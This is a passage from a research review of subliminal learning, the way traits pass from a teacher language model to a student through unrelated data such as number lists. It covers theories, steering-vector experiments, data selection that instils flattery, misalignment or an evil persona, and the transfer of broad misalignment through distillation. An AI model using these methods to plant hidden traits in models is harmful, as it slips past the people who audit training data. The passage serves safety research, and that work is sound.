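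With $F$ for the matrix that takes the place of $J^TJ$, the first step is proportional to $F\Delta$, which had a low cosine similarity with the teacher's vector. Further steps correct this distortion. Along a direction where $F$ has eigenvalue $\lambda$, the student has recovered a fraction

$$1 - (1 - \eta\lambda)^k$$

of the teacher's component after $k$ steps. For $\eta\lambda = 0.1$ this is 88 per cent after 20 steps, and for $\eta\lambda = 0.001$ it is only 2 per cent. The student therefore first learns the components that influence number lists most. When Chen, Ding and colleagues gave Qwen students the teacher's full probabilities, 500 lists were enough for almost exact recovery. After 10,000 steps, the students had recovered 99 per cent of the component in the fastest group of directions and 77 per cent in the slowest.

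Students that trained on sampled tokens did much worse, even with tens of thousands of lists. Sampling adds random errors, and the later steps that restore slow components also amplify these errors. With $N$ training tokens, the expected squared error along a direction eventually approaches

$$\frac{1}{N\lambda}.$$

With 500 lists, the overall error was smallest after 100 steps and then rose, while with 8,000 lists it kept falling until step 880. New replies to the same 500 prompts helped as much as replies to new prompts, so extra data helped mainly by averaging out noise, not by revealing previously invisible parts of the vector.

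Combining this formula with the linear layer gives a rough estimate of how much data a fact would need. For random inputs, $\lambda$ for the fact is 1/16,384 of $\lambda$ for the constant shift, so the student would need 16,384 times as many sampled tokens to learn the fact as accurately. If a preference takes 30,000 lists, a fact of equal strength would take around 500 million. This estimate is speculative, because Chen, Ding and colleagues tested only steering vectors and caution that other traits may involve larger and less linear changes. Still, it suggests that logit distillation should improve the transfer of facts more than the transfer of dispositions.

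### Limits of the derivation

The derivation assumes shared starting weights. Without them, the student's $J$ differs from the teacher's, so the student's step need not point towards $\Delta$. Yet *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found transfer between language models that differ in starting weights, training data, size or architecture, so some other mechanism must contribute.

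Madl identified a route for preferences that consist of a single token. He removed a named entity's token from the distillation loss, but the student's probability for it still rose to 0.40 on average. The student apparently learned the preference from tokens with similar output vectors, the vectors a model uses to compute each token's logit. In one model, making the entity's output vector perpendicular to those of its neighbours almost eliminated the effect. Separately trained models develop similar relationships between output vectors, so this route doesn't require a shared starting point.

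The derivation also assumes plain gradient descent. Blank and colleagues found that students trained this way on number lists reached a low loss without acquiring the trait, while students trained with Adam acquired it reliably. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, rescales each weight's step according to the size of its recent gradients. This can turn the step away from $J^TJ\Delta$, so the proof that it never points away from the teacher no longer applies. The theorem therefore explains why transfer is possible better than it explains how strong the effect is in experiments.

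### System prompts as directions

A different theory leaves weights out altogether. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, start from the probability that a model $M$ gives a response $r$ to a prompt $p$ under a system prompt $s$. They assume that

$$\log \Pr\nolimits_M[r \mid p, s] \approx \langle \phi(s), \psi(p, r)\rangle,$$

where $\phi$ assigns a vector to every system prompt and $\psi$ assigns one to every pair of prompt and response. If one writes the log-probabilities into an enormous table, with a row for each system prompt and a column for each pair, the assumption means that a matrix of rank $d$ approximates the table well. Aden-Ali and colleagues suggest thinking of $d$ as about 10,000.

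*Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) provides the evidence for this assumption. It found that the $i$-th singular value of such tables, which measures how much the $i$-th most important dimension contributes, falls roughly as $i^{-\alpha}$. When $\alpha$ is above 1/2, a fixed rank achieves a given accuracy however large the table becomes. The structure is absent before training and appears early in pretraining. According to Syla and Li's (2026) write-up of a lecture by Abhishek Shetty, the researchers also used this structure to generate coherent answers to a prompt by combining a model's outputs on unrelated and even nonsensical prompts. If outputs on nonsensical prompts contain that much information about answers to other prompts, it is less surprising that number lists contain some information about owls.

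Let $\varnothing$ stand for an empty system prompt. The owl prompt $s$ then corresponds to the direction $\phi(s) - \phi(\varnothing)$, and it changes the log-probability of any response by

$$\log \Pr\nolimits_M[r \mid p, s] - \log \Pr\nolimits_M[r \mid p] \approx \langle \phi(s) - \phi(\varnothing), \psi(p, r)\rangle.$$

For number lists that the owl-loving teacher writes, the left-hand side is positive on average, because a model tends to produce the responses that its prompt has made more probable. The lists therefore point slightly in the owl direction on average. For example, if that direction is $(1, 0)$, two lists might have the vectors $(0.1, 2)$ and $(0.1, -2)$. Neither is close to the owl direction, but their sum, $(0.2, 0)$, points exactly along it.

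Aden-Ali and colleagues also assume that fine-tuning leaves $\psi$ almost unchanged and mainly moves $\phi(\varnothing)$, the model's default position. Training on the lists increases $\langle\phi(\varnothing), \psi(p_i, r_i)\rangle$ for each list $i$, which moves $\phi(\varnothing)$ towards the sum of the $\psi$ vectors. The student then behaves somewhat as if it had received the owl prompt.

If this is right, ordinary data should contain the same kind of signal. To test this, Aden-Ali and colleagues used preference data, in which each prompt comes with a preferred response $r^+$ and a rejected one $r^-$. Their method, Logit-Linear Selection, calculates how much the system prompt increases the model's own preference for $r^+$ over $r^-$, and keeps the pairs with the largest increase. The model selects the data but doesn't write them, so this isn't subliminal learning in the strict sense.

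In experiments Shetty (2026) described in the lecture, OLMo2-7B-Instruct scored the examples in a standard dataset for training helpful assistants, and the researchers kept the top-scoring tenth. They removed examples that mentioned the target animal and, when testing foreign languages, removed every example that wasn't in English. They then trained students to favour the preferred responses and tested them without a system prompt. One student compared a budget to a garden and warned of "the elephant in the bushes". Others answered in a language absent from their training data or took on the persona of an evil ruler. The effects also appeared in students from other model families. Hu and colleagues repeated the selection for flattery and misalignment. In all the student models they tested, both traits became stronger than after training on randomly chosen pairs.

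A theorem supports the method under the low-rank assumption. Training shifts a student's preference for $r^+$ over $r^-$, and across the dataset these shifts provably correlate with those the system prompt causes in the original model. The correlation doesn't shrink towards zero, but this doesn't guarantee that the student behaves as if it had the prompt.

The theory doesn't fully explain some other results. Aden-Ali and colleagues treat $\psi$ as approximately the same in all models, which explains why selected data work across model families but makes it puzzling that number lists usually don't. $\psi$ may be more similar across models for ordinary text than for arbitrary numbers. The effect of rank is also unexplained. In *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, transfer from selected preference pairs became stronger as the LoRA rank increased, the opposite of the trend with number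 lists. The required rank therefore depends on the data and the training method as well as on the trait.

### What a system prompt can express

A system prompt can state a fact as well as a preference. The sentence "Marie Curie was born in Paris" has its own vector $\phi(s)$, and the theory does not exclude it from transfer. The student should move in the direction of $\phi(s)$ to the extent that the sentence changes which numbers the teacher writes. A prompted fact might even transfer better than a stored one, because the prompted fact is in the teacher's context while the teacher writes numbers, whereas the stored fact is nearly inactive. But the sentence might affect the numbers only by bringing up Curie, Paris or biography in general. The student could learn the birthplace itself only if the lists differed from those written under "Marie Curie was born in Lyon" in a way that the student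 connects with her birthplace.

The low-rank approximation could also miss a single fact. It fits the table of log-probabilities well overall, but one person's birthplace affects only a tiny share of the columns, and an approximation could be wrong in all of them with almost no increase in total error. Its success is therefore better evidence about broad dispositions than about isolated facts.

The theory allows less transfer for large bodies of knowledge. If fine-tuning changes only $\phi(\varnothing)$, the student has about 10,000 numbers to adjust, which isn't enough to set a much larger collection of unrelated facts independently. A new skill is also hard to add unless some system prompt could already bring it out. Syla and Li accordingly describe subliminal effects as amplifying tendencies the model already has rather than transmitting entirely new information. The strongest version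 of that view conflicts with a result from Dubiński and colleagues, in which the student learned part of an arbitrary function that no model could have known from pretraining.

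## Whether students learn the teacher's direction

If a trait passes from teacher to student as a constant shift, training should move the student's activations in the same direction as the system prompt moved the teacher's. Adding this direction to an untrained model should produce the trait, and removing it from either model should weaken the transfer. Several groups tested these predictions in 2026. They agree that students can learn a teacher's direction, but disagree on how much of the transfer it explains.

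### Two vectors and four interventions

Blank and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma 3 4B system prompts for traits such as a liking for cats, a love of haiku and a pirate persona. They then defined one vector for the teacher and one for the student. Let $h_0(s, x)$ be the original model's activations for a number request $x$ under the system prompt $s$, and let $h_1(s, x)$ be the trained student's activations. The two vectors are

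$$v_T = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h_0(s_{\text{trait}}, x) - h_0(s_{\text{neutral}}, x)\big], \qquad v_S = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h_1(s_{\text{neutral}}, x) - h_0(s_{\text{neutral}}, x)\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over number requests. The teacher vector $v_T$ is the average effect of the trait prompt, and the student vector $v_S$ is the average effect of training.

Over the first 1,000 training steps, the cosine similarity between the student's shift and $v_T$ rose steadily for every trait. For control students, which trained on numbers written under a neutral prompt, it stayed around 0.1. The rise might come entirely from what the trait prompts have in common, since most of them tell the model to love something and think about it all the time. Blank and colleagues therefore subtracted the average over all traits from each vector. After that, each student's vector was still similar to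 its own teacher's and typically unrelated to the other teachers'.

The researchers tested whether these vectors cause the transfer. When they removed $v_T$ from a teacher's activations while it wrote numbers, with the trait prompt still in place, its students acquired almost none of the trait. When they dropped the prompt and added $v_T$ instead, the students acquired the trait. Adding $v_S$ to the original model produced the trait without training. Replacing the component of a trained student's activations along $v_S$ with the original model's component removed more than half of the trait.

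The results were similar when the transfer data were code or paraphrased text, and when the teacher's preference for cats came from fine-tuning on 400 questions and answers. Students of the fine-tuned teacher chose cats only 19.2 per cent of the time. Adding $v_S$ to the original model reproduced 58 per cent of this preference, and removing $v_S$ from the student eliminated over 80 per cent of it.

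The phrase "a single steering vector" fits each intervention better than the whole process. In the main Qwen experiments, Blank and colleagues took the teacher's vector from layer 23 when they added it and from layer 20 when they removed it. They took the student's vector from layer 10 and added it at every layer. These choices make it easier to find a vector that works. Even so, they acknowledge that $v_S$ doesn't fully reproduce Qwen's acquired liking for cats, and that removing it doesn't fully eliminate the preference. The results were also less clear after ten epochs of training than after two.

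They also measured how much $v_T$ reproduces of the cat prompt's effect on the numbers. Qwen's average prediction error on the teacher's lists was 0.727 per token without the prompt and about 0.586 with it. Adding $v_T$ in every layer, at the marker that opens the model's turn, reduced the error from 0.727 to 0.682. This is about 32 per cent of the reduction the prompt produced, although adding the vector at more positions might have accounted for more.

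### Arbitrary directions and accidental links

Students can learn a teacher's direction from number lists even when the direction has no meaning. Blank and colleagues steered teachers with random vectors, random directions from a sparse autoencoder, and vectors for traits such as happiness and Shakespearean language. In every case, the students' shifts at the steered layer reached a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the teacher's vector. Students visibly showed a trait only if the vector could produce it when added directly to a model. Vectors for baby talk and Gen Z slang had little effect on the teachers' ordinary answers, and their students showed little of the trait despite having learned the vectors. The same condition helps explain why only some animal preferences transfer.

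This is good evidence that unrelated data can carry a single direction, but the MNIST experiment suggests that such data can also carry more. When Blank and colleagues let the student change only its bias terms, which add a constant vector at each layer, it classified digits with close to the 10 per cent accuracy expected by chance. The ability did transfer when they trained all the weights. In that small network, what passes from teacher to student must therefore depend on the input.

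The transfer between language models failed almost completely unless the teacher and student were the same model. After training on data from a Qwen2.5-7B teacher with a preference for cats, Qwen2.5-7B students named cats in 67.7 per cent of their answers, up from 2 per cent. In students of four other Qwen2.5 sizes, the share rose by at most 0.7 percentage points. Between Qwen and OLMo-3-7B, preferences for cats, dogs and tigers mostly stayed the same or fell, and the largest rise was 1.3 points.

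Blank and colleagues attribute this to accidental links in one model's weights, much as Hadley and Gultepe do. A steering vector also has effects that are meaningful in any model, such as mentions of cats, but filtering removes these and leaves only the accidental ones. Consistent with this, steering OLMo with its own trait vectors made it worse at predicting the numbers from a Qwen teacher with the same trait.

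To test the role of accidental links, Hadley and Gultepe added random noise to the weights of Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The noise's standard deviation was 10 per cent of that of each weight matrix in Gemma and 15 per cent in Llama, where they did not change the attention weights. They then used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. Noise should weaken the transfer if meaningful associations carry the preference, for example if a model that loves cats writes more nines because cats have nine lives. Instead, the change in preference became 1.9 times as large in Gemma and 1.3 times as large in Llama, averaged over ten random seeds.

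The noise hardly changed the models' initial preferences, but it might also have strengthened the transfer by making the students easier to change. Hadley and Gultepe tried only one version of the test and don't regard it as proof that such links drive subliminal learning in unmodified models.

### Teachers steered with a trained vector

A system prompt can affect a model in many ways, which makes it hard to know what the student should have learned. Morgulis and Hewitt avoided this problem by steering the teacher with one known vector. They kept the model's weights fixed and trained the vector to make a target answer as probable as possible after a set of questions. They then added the vector at every token, across a band of layers, while the teacher wrote numbers. The targets were nine animals and eight phrases, such as "AI is superior to humans". Prompted teachers passed on their animal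 preferences in only one of four models (Qwen2.5-7B), but steered teachers did so in all four.

The student's shift was similar to the teacher's vector and strongest around the steered layers. When Morgulis and Hewitt started the steered band at a later layer, the layer of greatest similarity also moved later. When they subtracted the vector from the teacher's activations instead of adding it, the student's shift generally pointed the opposite way. The number lists therefore contain information about which layers the experimenters steered, presumably because later layers process an early addition differently from a late one.

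In another test, the researchers tried to recover the teacher's vector from the data without using a student. They froze the original model and trained a new vector, along with its strength and band of layers, to improve the model's predictions of the steered teacher's lists. The trained vector had a high cosine similarity with the teacher's vector, whereas the same procedure on unsteered lists gave a similarity near zero.

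To interpret the recovered vectors, the researchers used them to steer the model at a range of strengths while asking it neutral questions such as "Where was that?", then had GPT-4o guess the target animal or phrase from the responses. This worked better for animals than for phrases. With the vector for "I hate immigrants", Qwen expressed hatred but directed it at Chinese people.

Training made the phrases more probable, but the students still rarely said them. Because the vector can be recovered from the numbers, Morgulis and Hewitt conclude that the data contain enough information and that the students' earlier training, including safety training, keeps them from expressing the bias.

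The teacher's change was a constant vector by design, so these results can't show that a system prompt also acts like one. Vector recovery failed in the preliminary experiments with prompted teachers.

### Students of prompted teachers

Hadley and Gultepe compared prompted and steered teachers in Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, and both kinds passed on animal preferences in both models. The researchers averaged each student's change in activations over 512 ordinary number lists and compared it, layer by layer, with a vector for the animal. For students of steered teachers, the similarity peaked sharply at the steered layer, and the change promoted tokens such as "Cats". For students of prompted teachers, there was only a slight similarity in the last few layers. The change promoted tokens mostly unrelated to the animal, although one Gemma student's list included "adorable" and "foxes".

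They then froze each model and used the number lists to train a single vector, in layer 14 of Gemma or layer 21 of Llama. This vector transferred the preference more strongly than LoRA did when the lists came from steered teachers, but didn't transfer it reliably when they came from prompted teachers. Poor optimisation alone probably doesn't explain the failure, since the same procedure worked on the steered data.

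Hu and colleagues found the reverse pattern when they tried to recover a prompt. If the teacher wrote its lists under the prompt $s^*$, the original model's expected prediction error on those lists under another prompt $s$ is

$$L(s) = \text{constant} + \mathbb{E}_x\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, s^*)\,\big\|\,p(\cdot \mid x, s)\big).$$

The second term measures how far apart the two prompts' output probabilities are. It is zero only if the probabilities are identical, so with enough data no other prompt fits as well as the teacher's own. Searching every possible prompt is impractical, so the method first trains 128 free vectors in place of the prompt's tokens. It then prompts the model to describe these vectors in words and keeps the sentences that best predict the numbers.

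For Qwen2.5-7B, 18 of 20 recovered prompts named the right animal. One described an assistant "with a profound love for cats". The method also recovered the animal from the lists of Llama teachers whose students' preferences had hardly changed. It was much less reliable when the teacher was steered.

This suggests that the Llama students failed because LoRA training didn't turn the information in their data into a preference. Hu and colleagues tried to make training more like learning a new prompt, either by adding 16 meaningless tokens to the student's system prompt or by training only the embedding matrix, which supplies the initial vector for each token. Both changes strengthened the transfer and made it occur in the Llama models. So it is easier to recover a vector from a steered teacher's data and a prompt from a prompted teacher's data. This would be surprising if a prompt acted just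 like one constant vector.

### How far the measurements explain the conflict

The studies compared students to different kinds of vectors. Amjith and colleagues also tested Blank and colleagues' claim, using students of prompted teachers in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that handles both text and images.

| Study | Source of the teacher's trait | Vector compared with the student's shift | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
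| Blank and colleagues | mainly a system prompt | average effect of the same prompt on number requests | Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 4B |
| Amjith and colleagues | system prompt | average effect of the same prompt on questions about images | Qwen3-VL-8B |
| Morgulis and Hewitt | trained vector | the trained vector | Qwen2.5-7B, DeepSeek 7B, Llama 3.2 3B, Phi-3-mini |
| Hadley and Gultepe | system prompt or extracted vector | activation after "Tell me about" the animal, minus the average over 55 animals | Gemma 2B, Llama 3.1 8B |

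Hadley and Gultepe had added their animal vector to their steered teachers but not to their prompted ones. The vector comes from a request for information about an animal, whereas the system prompt told the teacher to love the animal. A student could therefore copy the prompt's effect closely without matching this vector.

Subtracting the average over 55 animals widens the gap. Suppose that the prompts for different animals shift a model along vectors of length one, and that any two of these have a cosine similarity of $c$. If there are many animals, subtracting the average leaves a vector whose cosine similarity with the original is about

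$$\sqrt{1-c}.$$

In Amjith and colleagues' experiments, $c$ ranged from 0.88 to 0.98 across teachers with different traits. At those values, even a student that copied its teacher's prompt vector exactly would have a similarity of only 0.14 to 0.35 with the centred version of that vector. The low similarity for students of prompted teachers is therefore weak evidence that they didn't learn their teacher's direction.

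The same problem could explain why Hadley and Gultepe found so few animal words. When Amjith and colleagues ranked 12,688 English words by closeness to each student's average shift, generic words such as "awesome" came first, and the trait was never in the top ten. After they subtracted the shifts of students with other traits, the trait was in the top ten for 26 of 30 students.

Amjith and colleagues' comparison supports a moderate version of Blank and colleagues' claim. A student's average shift had a cosine similarity of 0.63 with its teacher's prompt vector, and the student moved 26 per cent of the way along that vector. With the average over related traits subtracted, the similarity was 0.31 with the student's own teacher and −0.15 with the other teachers.

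However, the choice of animal vector can't explain why training a new vector on the lists of prompted teachers failed, since that test didn't use one. Hadley and Gultepe allowed the vector in only one layer, while Blank and colleagues often added theirs in all layers, but this difference may not explain the failure, because Morgulis and Hewitt let training choose the layers and also failed. A more likely explanation is that the vector that best predicts the numbers isn't the one that best produces the trait. A prompt changes the numbers in many ways, and a single vector trained to imitate those numbers may capture the most predictable changes and miss the liking for cats. Blank and colleagues avoided this problem by extracting $v_S$ from a student that had already acquired the trait through LoRA.

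The prediction errors also suggest that one vector is a poor substitute for a prompt. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the error was 0.523 with an empty prompt, 0.437 with the recovered prompts and 0.410 with the teacher's own prompt. The recovered prompts achieved about 76 per cent of the reduction that the teacher's prompt did, compared with 32 per cent for $v_T$. This comparison favours the recovered prompts, because Hu and colleagues chose them to reduce this error.

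The part of the change that affects the trait may still be nearly constant. Amjith and colleagues measured how much their animal students' activations changed on 160 unrelated images. The average shift accounted for 81 per cent of the squared change along the direction that separates pictures of the student's animal from pictures of other animals, but only 44 per cent across all directions. A student could learn a complicated imitation of a prompt while its liking for cats depended mainly on a constant shift, which would fit both sets of results. Dubiński and colleagues similarly conclude that steering vectors may explain some but not all subliminal transfer.

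### Preference, persona or active concept

A student that often names cats may have learned a preference for cats or just a tendency to mention them. Most experiments can't distinguish the two because the teacher is set up to favor the target animal. Amjith and colleagues also trained students on numbers from teachers whose prompts told them to hate the target animal, or only to think about it all the time.

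The student's shift on unrelated images was similar whether the teacher loved, hated or only thought about owls or the colour crimson. Adding the student's average text shift to every token of the original model more than reproduced this image shift. The researchers also used cat students as the text encoder of Qwen-Image, which generates pictures. When the prompt asked for a loved animal, the share of pictures with cats rose by 16.5 percentage points with students of a cat-loving teacher and by 7.8 with students of a cat-hating one. For a hated animal, the increases were 25.2 and 15.1 points. A student that had learned to like cats should have produced fewer of them when asked for an animal it hated.

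The students' written answers were less consistent. When asked which animal they loved, students of the cat-hating teacher named a cat 39 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent for students of the cat-loving teacher and 8 per cent for the original model. When asked which animal it hated, one of the cat-hating teacher's three students named a cat in 60 per cent of its answers, but the other two almost never did.

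The results for crimson look more like a preference. Students named it as their favourite colour in 65 per cent of answers if their teacher loved it and in 3 per cent if their teacher hated it. For owls, the figures were 9 and 0 per cent. Even so, students whose teachers hated owls or crimson gave that answer roughly 5 to 40 times its original probability when asked for a favourite.

The teacher's hatred does leave a mark on the student's weights. To find it, Amjith and colleagues scored a word $w$ by

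$$s(w) = \sum_m \lVert \hat\tau_w^T \Delta W_m \rVert^2,$$

where $\hat\tau_w$ is the direction for that word in the original model and $\Delta W_m$ is the LoRA change to weight matrix $m$. The score is high if the changed weights can push activations strongly along the word's direction. For all 19 students of loving teachers, the trait ranked among the top three English words. For 19 students of hating teachers, negative words such as "coward" and "stressful" came first instead.

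To account for possible general negativity with no link to owls, Amjith and colleagues used an adjusted score to rank phrases that combine an attitude with a name. For 18 of the 19 students of "hate" teachers, "hate" with the right target scored higher than "love" with it. The students' weights therefore seem to pick up the attitude along with the concept, but the attitude doesn't reliably control the students' answers. These students were trained on sampled numbers, and Amjith and colleagues think logit distillation might transfer the attitude better.

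Students can pick up a teacher's distinctive manner as well as its topic. In examples that Blank and colleagues selected, a student of the haiku-loving teacher wrote a three-line poem when asked to describe a river, and a student of the pirate teacher introduced itself as Captain Jack. These students seem to have picked up a persona, since a more active concept alone might only have made them mention haiku or ships. A study with teachers that have an active concept of pirates but no pirate persona would be a stronger test.

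### Broad misalignment

Harmful behaviour matters more for safety than favourite animals, and it can be more complicated than a preference. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, studied how it transfers from teachers fine-tuned on one narrow kind of harmful response. Each kind paired one of three topics (medicine, finance or sport) with one of four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique or summarisation), so a teacher might learn only to give bad medical advice. The student started from the same aligned model as the teacher and trained on harmless prompts.

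The researchers compared three training methods. The first two were training on the teacher's sampled responses and logit distillation. In the third, on-policy distillation, the student writes the responses itself and the teacher only supplies the probability of each token. If $p_S$ and $p_T$ are the student's and teacher's probabilities, training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_S}\sum_i \big[\log p_S(z_i \mid z_{<i}) - \log p_T(z_i \mid z_{<i})\big],$$

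where $z_i$ is the $i$-th token of a response $z$. The student therefore becomes less likely to write tokens that the teacher finds improbable.

The Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct teachers gave misaligned but coherent answers 83.3 per cent of the time on average, compared with 6.7 per cent for the original model. The students' average rates were as follows.

| Training method | Broad everyday prompts | Maths problems |
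|---|---|---|
| Teacher's sampled responses | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| Logit distillation | 71.5% | 31.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2% | 24.5% |

Unlike number lists, the everyday prompts were related to the teacher's training, since they covered the same four tasks on a wider range of topics. Another model removed visibly misaligned responses before the student trained on the teacher's text, but mildly bad advice might have passed the filter. The maths results are closer to strict subliminal learning. Students trained on maths showed much less misalignment than those trained on everyday prompts, even though they saw 6.25 times as many examples per epoch.

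Two further tests show that the text needn't contain the harmful behaviour. In one, Askin and colleagues replaced the teacher's maths solutions with the dataset's reference solutions and trained students on the teacher's probabilities for those solutions. The students still gave misaligned answers 21.8 per cent of the time. In the other, they filtered out misaligned responses during on-policy distillation. This removed 15 to 20 per cent of the student's responses but didn't reduce the misalignment it acquired. Training misaligned students with an aligned teacher brought them back close to the original model's behaviour under all three methods.

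The student's pattern of misbehaviour also resembled that of the teacher supplying the probabilities, even when another model had written the responses. One Qwen3-14B teacher had learned to be harmful in medical tutoring and another in summarising texts about sport. Students trained on the first teacher's responses and probabilities were misaligned on 65.2 per cent of medical tutoring prompts and 25.8 per cent of sports summaries. The rates were almost the same (61.5 and 26.5 per cent) when the second teacher wrote the responses and the first supplied the probabilities. When the first teacher wrote the responses and the second supplied the probabilities, the rates were 5.0 and 19.5 per cent.

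The first teacher's students were misaligned more often in medical tutoring than in sports summaries, while the second teacher's students were misaligned more often in sports summaries. If both teachers had passed on the same misalignment direction at different strengths, both groups would probably have misbehaved most on the same task. The teachers could have transferred different constant vectors, or changes that depend on the task, but these behavioural results can't show which.

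## What predicts how strongly a trait transfers

Number lists transfer a preference for some animals much more readily than for others. Nief and colleagues produced Qwen students that favoured cats, eagles, owls or wolves, but could not produce one that favoured dolphins. If a student acquires a trait by learning its teacher's vector, researchers should be able to use the vector to predict such differences before training any student. The preference should transfer if the vector makes the original model name the animal, and not otherwise.

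### Sixteen animals

Blank and colleagues tested this prediction on 16 animals in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They added each prompted teacher's vector to the original model and recorded how often the model then named the animal. They also trained a student on each teacher's number lists. The steered model's rate correlated with the student's rate (ρ = 0.752). Steering never worked for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and none of these four preferences transferred.

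The peacock didn't fit the pattern at first. Steering often made the model name it, but the student hadn't acquired the preference after two passes through the data. After ten passes, the student named peacocks about as often as the steered model did. A stricter test would also train students for ten passes on the data for the four unsteerable animals, since slow transfer and no transfer can look the same after two.

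The same relationship appeared in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. Steering these models with a strong enough vector made them name the animal in answer to any question, including one about their least favourite animal. Blank and colleagues therefore considered only steering that produced the animal in less than 10 per cent of answers about least favourites, and used whichever worked best on questions about favourites.

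They conclude that a system prompt doesn't transfer if a steering vector approximates it poorly. But steering could also fail because the prompt's average effect during number requests is too weak to change the model's favourite animal, however well the vector captures that effect. Their explanation is closer to this second possibility, as they suggest that the model represents some animals only weakly, so a student can learn the vector without changing its answers.

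The strength of the teacher's own preference is a much simpler measure than the effect of steering with the teacher's vector, and it can predict transfer at least as well. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* compared 102 teachers, all versions of the small language model Pythia-160M fine-tuned to prefer dogs. The teacher's preference had a rank correlation of 0.859 with the student's, compared with 0.796 for steering. The two measures may overlap, because a teacher with a stronger preference presumably also has a longer vector. All the teachers had the same trait, so this result can't explain why a preference for cats transfers better than one for frogs. The teacher's preference explained 73.8 per cent of the variation in transfer ranks when the student was the original model, but only 12.2 to 43.8 per cent for students with different starting weights or training data.

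How strongly a trait transfers depends partly on chance. Morgulis and Hewitt found that the same trait could transfer strongly with one random seed and weakly with another. Nief and colleagues traced most of this variation to the seed used to generate the number lists, and much less to the training seed. Two sets of lists from the same teacher can therefore give different results, and no measurement of the teacher's vector could predict the difference.

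### Transfer to related traits

Counting only the teacher's own animal can miss part of what the student learns. Students of wolf-loving teachers, for instance, often name the wolverine. Zhao and Zhong studied such cases by measuring how a teacher with trait $z$ changes the probability of every possible answer $z'$:

$$\mathrm{SL}(z, z') = \mathbb{E}_q \log \frac{p_z(z' \mid q)}{p_0(z' \mid q)}.$$

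Here $p_z$ is the probability that the trained student assigns to an answer, $p_0$ is the original model's probability, and the average is over ten questions such as "What's your favorite color?" A gain of 1 means the probability has typically grown by a factor of about 2.7. The gains for 30 traits form a 30 by 30 matrix, with the gains for the teachers' own traits on the diagonal.

Zhao and Zhong computed 30 such matrices for traits such as favourite animals, colours and cities. They used five models and several kinds of transfer data, including numbers, chemical symbols and Python code. They sorted each set of traits into six groups, such as shades of red or cities in one region. In all 30 matrices, transfer between different traits was stronger within groups than across them. This comparison corrects for teachers that raise every answer and for answers that every teacher raises.

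In 678 of 900 cases (75.3 per cent), some other trait gained more than the teacher's own. For example, a teacher that loved emerald could raise the probability of "green" more than that of "emerald". In 56.4 per cent of cases, another trait from the same group gained more than the teacher's. The teacher's own trait still came first in 24.7 per cent of cases, compared with the 3.3 per cent (one in 30) expected if the gains had nothing to do with the teacher. Measuring gains on a logarithmic scale favours answers that were improbable to begin with, but other traits often had higher final probabilities too.

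Group-to-group transfer was broadly similar across models, with a median correlation between pairs of models of 0.72 for cities, 0.59 for colours and 0.46 for animals. The links between particular numbers and traits seem to be accidents of each model's weights, but the relationships between traits are apparently much more consistent across models.

### Activations compared with outputs

Zhao and Zhong then tested six ways to predict the matrix without training a student. The most successful resembled Blank and colleagues' method. To predict how much an emerald teacher would raise "green", Zhao and Zhong added 0.3 times the emerald prompt's average shift at every layer and measured the change in the probability of "green".

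Another measure, output drift, uses only the model's output probabilities. It compares how the emerald and green prompts change the probabilities of the numbers from 00 to 99, and predicts strong transfer if the changes are similar. Three other measures use entangled numbers, an idea from Zur and colleagues. A number is entangled with a colour if telling the model to love the number makes it more likely to name the colour.

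The table gives the correlations with actual transfer in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each range covers colours, cities, animals and trees.

| Student's training data | Steering with the prompt's vector | Output drift | Entangled-number measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled number lists | 0.35 to 0.80 | 0.28 to 0.63 | −0.13 to 0.28 |
| Teacher's probabilities for numbers | 0.49 to 0.81 | 0.42 to 0.72 | −0.11 to 0.17 |
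| Teacher's probabilities for 100 random tokens | 0.64 to 0.81 | 0.45 to 0.67 | 0.04 to 0.44 |

(For random tokens, the last column applies the same idea to tokens instead of numbers.)

Steering predicted transfer better than output drift in all 12 settings, but it had an advantage because Zhao and Zhong evaluated it on the same ten questions as the students. Output drift is also symmetric, so it can't explain why colour A raises colour B more than B raises A. It covers only the first number after each prompt. The sixth measure, which compares the prompt's vector with a vector trained to produce the answer, did about as well as steering.

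These results support the idea that activation directions matter for transfer, though Zhao and Zhong describe the evidence as correlational. Emerald is a kind of green, so almost any measure that reflects the meanings of the two words should predict some transfer between them. None of the six measures compares meanings directly, so it is hard to tell how much the geometry adds beyond similarity in meaning.

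### How a related trait can win

In the colour experiments, the students had changed in much the same way after 43 of 471 training steps, whatever their teacher's favourite colour. The original model had strongly preferred blue, and the average log-probability of "blue" fell for 29 of the 30 teachers while most other colours gained. The matrix had an effective rank of 1.09 at that point, so one pattern accounted for nearly all of it. By the end of training, the effective rank was 4.74, and the correlation between steering and transfer to other colours had risen from 0.15 to 0.74. The vectors therefore predict the eventual differences between students much better than the early shared change.

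The probabilities of four shades of red rose together for the first 50 training steps in a student whose teacher was prompted to love vermilion. Then "red" and "scarlet" rose faster. By the end, "red" was typically about 54,000 times as probable as in a control student and "scarlet" about 500 times, while "vermilion" was only 17 per cent more probable. This may be because the vermilion prompt's vector consists mostly of a component common to all reds. A student that learned this component well and the rest poorly would name the most familiar red.

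Prompt vectors also help predict what happens when a teacher has two favourite colours. Zhao and Zhong subtracted the average over all 30 colours from each vector, then randomly chose 50 pairs of colours with vectors pointing in similar directions and 50 with vectors pointing in opposing directions. Relative to a control student, one colour gained and the other lost in 58 per cent of the opposing pairs and 22 per cent of the similar pairs.

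When Zhao and Zhong gave each colour equal weight, the average gain was 2.2 for similar pairs and 0.5 for opposing ones, which is consistent with the idea that opposing vectors cancel. Without equal weighting, the average was about 1.7 for both kinds of pair, but some colours appeared more often than others.

### LoRA rank and the amount of data

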